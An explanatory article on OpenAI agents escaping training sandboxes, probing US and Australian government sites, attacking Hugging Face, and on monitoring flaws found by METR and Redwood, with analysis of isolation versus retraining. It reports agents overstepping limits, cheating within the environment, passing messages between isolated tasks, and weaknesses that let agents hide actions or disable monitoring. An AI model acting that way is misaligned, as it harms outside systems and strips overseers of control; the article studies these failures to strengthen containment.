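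OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a written argument that the training run was safe. It "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring did detect this one. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the alert came about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer began work three minutes later. But the automatic stop did not trigger, and staff ended the run only after about two and a half hours. If this alert belonged to the most serious class, staff exceeded the limit OpenAI had announced in August by about two hours.

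OpenAI searched its records and found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in a similar way. The monitor had rated some of them as less severe than the company expected. Some alerts had also led to the wrong conclusion, because an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for was treated as a sign that it had not got out of the sandbox, even though its requests had. An operator that measures a restriction this way will overestimate how much it blocks, because the harm to prevent is the contact with outside systems, whether or not it helps the agent.

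OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and completed more red-teaming. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the reward signal had correctly penalised the escape.

OpenAI announced this pause hours after disclosing that its agents had overstepped their instructions on federal websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In one case, agents posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being asked. But OpenAI's own document links the pause to the separate escape of 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model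 escaped containment* (2026).

Sealing the training environments would not have prevented the summer incidents, which happened while agents were searching live websites. It also would not have prevented an incident in June, when an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax. The authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data.

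At the end of September, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

### Training without the internet

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its models now train without access to the live internet. Agents can still use browsers, other software and code, but only in a closed environment with a large stored collection of web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. They may communicate with each other only if OpenAI has authorised it. The company considers live access unnecessary for training and most evaluation.

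Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out. They found weaknesses in almost every connection the company had kept after July, as well as ways to escape from the virtual machines and pass messages between tasks that OpenAI had tried to isolate from each other. The company says it has fixed the flaws and told the makers of the affected software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in a data compression tool that many websites use. The exercise therefore also benefited people outside OpenAI.

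People had been asking OpenAI for months why it didn't just unplug its models. According to InfoCom, an anonymous security engineer at the company replied that training depends on many different tools and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the gain in safety would justify this for a company acting alone. OpenAI appears to have chosen to isolate only the environments that the models run in and leave the rest of the data centre connected. This disrupts less work, but the protection depends on software in which OpenAI's own agents had just found flaws. Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI was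 not acting entirely alone.

### Closing routes and changing the model

This history suggests that OpenAI kept closing individual routes without correcting its agents' underlying tendency to exceed their authorised scope, so they found other routes. The July repair failed almost at once. In September, a different model working on a different task got out through another gap, even though OpenAI had spent the summer working on its sandboxes. In both cases, an agent that could not complete its task looked for help beyond its limits. If that tendency is the root cause, the restrictions delay the next incident without making it much less likely.

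The opposite view is that OpenAI restricted its agents too little. On this view, removing the network and the tools is the right containment because it works even if no one can explain the tendency. An agent with no connection to the outside cannot attack another company, whatever it learned in training. The school district in Austin made a similar case for keeping Waymo's cars off the road at certain hours. The July and September escapes do not count against this view, because the environments were not really offline and both escapes went through connections that OpenAI had left in place.

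A simple calculation helps to separate the two. Let *N* be the number of runs, *a* the share in which an agent tries to exceed its limits, and *s* the chance that such an attempt reaches an outside system. The expected number of escapes is

*Nas*

If a model tried to escape in one run out of 1,000 and its chance of success, *s*, was 1% (both figures are invented), a million runs would produce ten escapes on average. Better isolation that cut *s* to 0.01% would reduce this to 0.1, and so would training that made attempts 100 times rarer. The two improvements are therefore equally effective during training. But when the model goes into service with access to the web, *s* rises to nearly 1. The isolated model would then cause about 1,000 incidents in a million runs, and the retrained one about ten.

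The calculation treats runs as independent, but in July agents shared what they had discovered, so one agent's success gave many others a way out. Some agents that read the message board refused to take part in the attack on Hugging Face, and one called it "clearly unethical". Their refusals did not stop the attack, because it needed only some of the agents.

For training, cutting off the internet is the better choice because it works now and the stored copy of the web preserves most of the value. OpenAI doesn't yet understand the tendency well enough to rely on removing it. But the restriction does not repair the models, and OpenAI sells agents whose purpose is to use the web. The September agent also tried to cheat within the stored copy before it tried to leave, so isolation keeps the behaviour from hurting other people but does not stop it during training.

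There is some evidence that OpenAI can reduce the tendency itself. After July, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during the cybersecurity tasks, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. The reduction may not last through very long tasks, because the long-running model had trouble remembering its instructions. Training can also make misbehaviour more common. OpenAI found that probing of forbidden systems and unauthorised messages between agents increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack.

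### Evidence that would settle the question

For each new model, OpenAI could publish how often agents try to exceed their limits per 1,000 tasks, counting both blocked and successful attempts. If the rate stays level or rises while no agent gets out, the isolation is stopping the agents but their tendency to try remains. If the rate falls on kinds of task not used in the new training, OpenAI is removing the cause. The company could also place harmless decoys in the offline environment, such as a fake outside chatbot, and record how many agents use them. OpenAI could then estimate what the model might do with real access without putting anyone at risk.

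If an agent escapes again through a connection that OpenAI chose to keep, the restriction was still too narrow, and the company can remove that connection. If the agent breaks through the isolation itself, removing more connections will not be enough. OpenAI's agents found weaknesses of both kinds before the restart. The company would need about 30,000 realistic escape attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 now succeeds, preferably using agents that had no part in finding the earlier flaws.

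All of these measurements depend on the monitor recording what agents do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, they estimated that the system could monitor 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as capable. Nobody would have counted any attempts in the remaining 6% to 25%. The researchers also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, and a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of recent actions. In principle, OpenAI's coding agents could also have bypassed their restrictions and done anything the person running them had permission to do.

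These findings describe the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the visit. The company has since told both groups that it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither group has verified this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had no right to disclose the redactions independently. As of 23 November, the publications listed on METR's website (2026) included no follow-up on OpenAI's monitoring. They did include a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, which also found new vulnerabilities, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI.

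An outside review is most useful before an operator lifts a restriction, when the findings can still change the decision. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after testing by its own agents. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood published their findings on a system that was by then more than two months old. An independent check of the new environment might have taken another three weeks, a significant delay but about as long as the pause OpenAI had accepted in August.

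The decision to restore internet access will need such a review even more. OpenAI says the ban will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not described those safeguards. It should publish the conditions now, including a maximum rate of attempts and a maximum time to stop a run. Outside researchers should then attack the system in the form OpenAI plans to use, check the repairs themselves, and be free to say publicly when OpenAI has withheld part of their findings. If the results are good enough, OpenAI could first give a few monitored tasks access to a short list of websites, as it did when it returned the long-running model to limited use.
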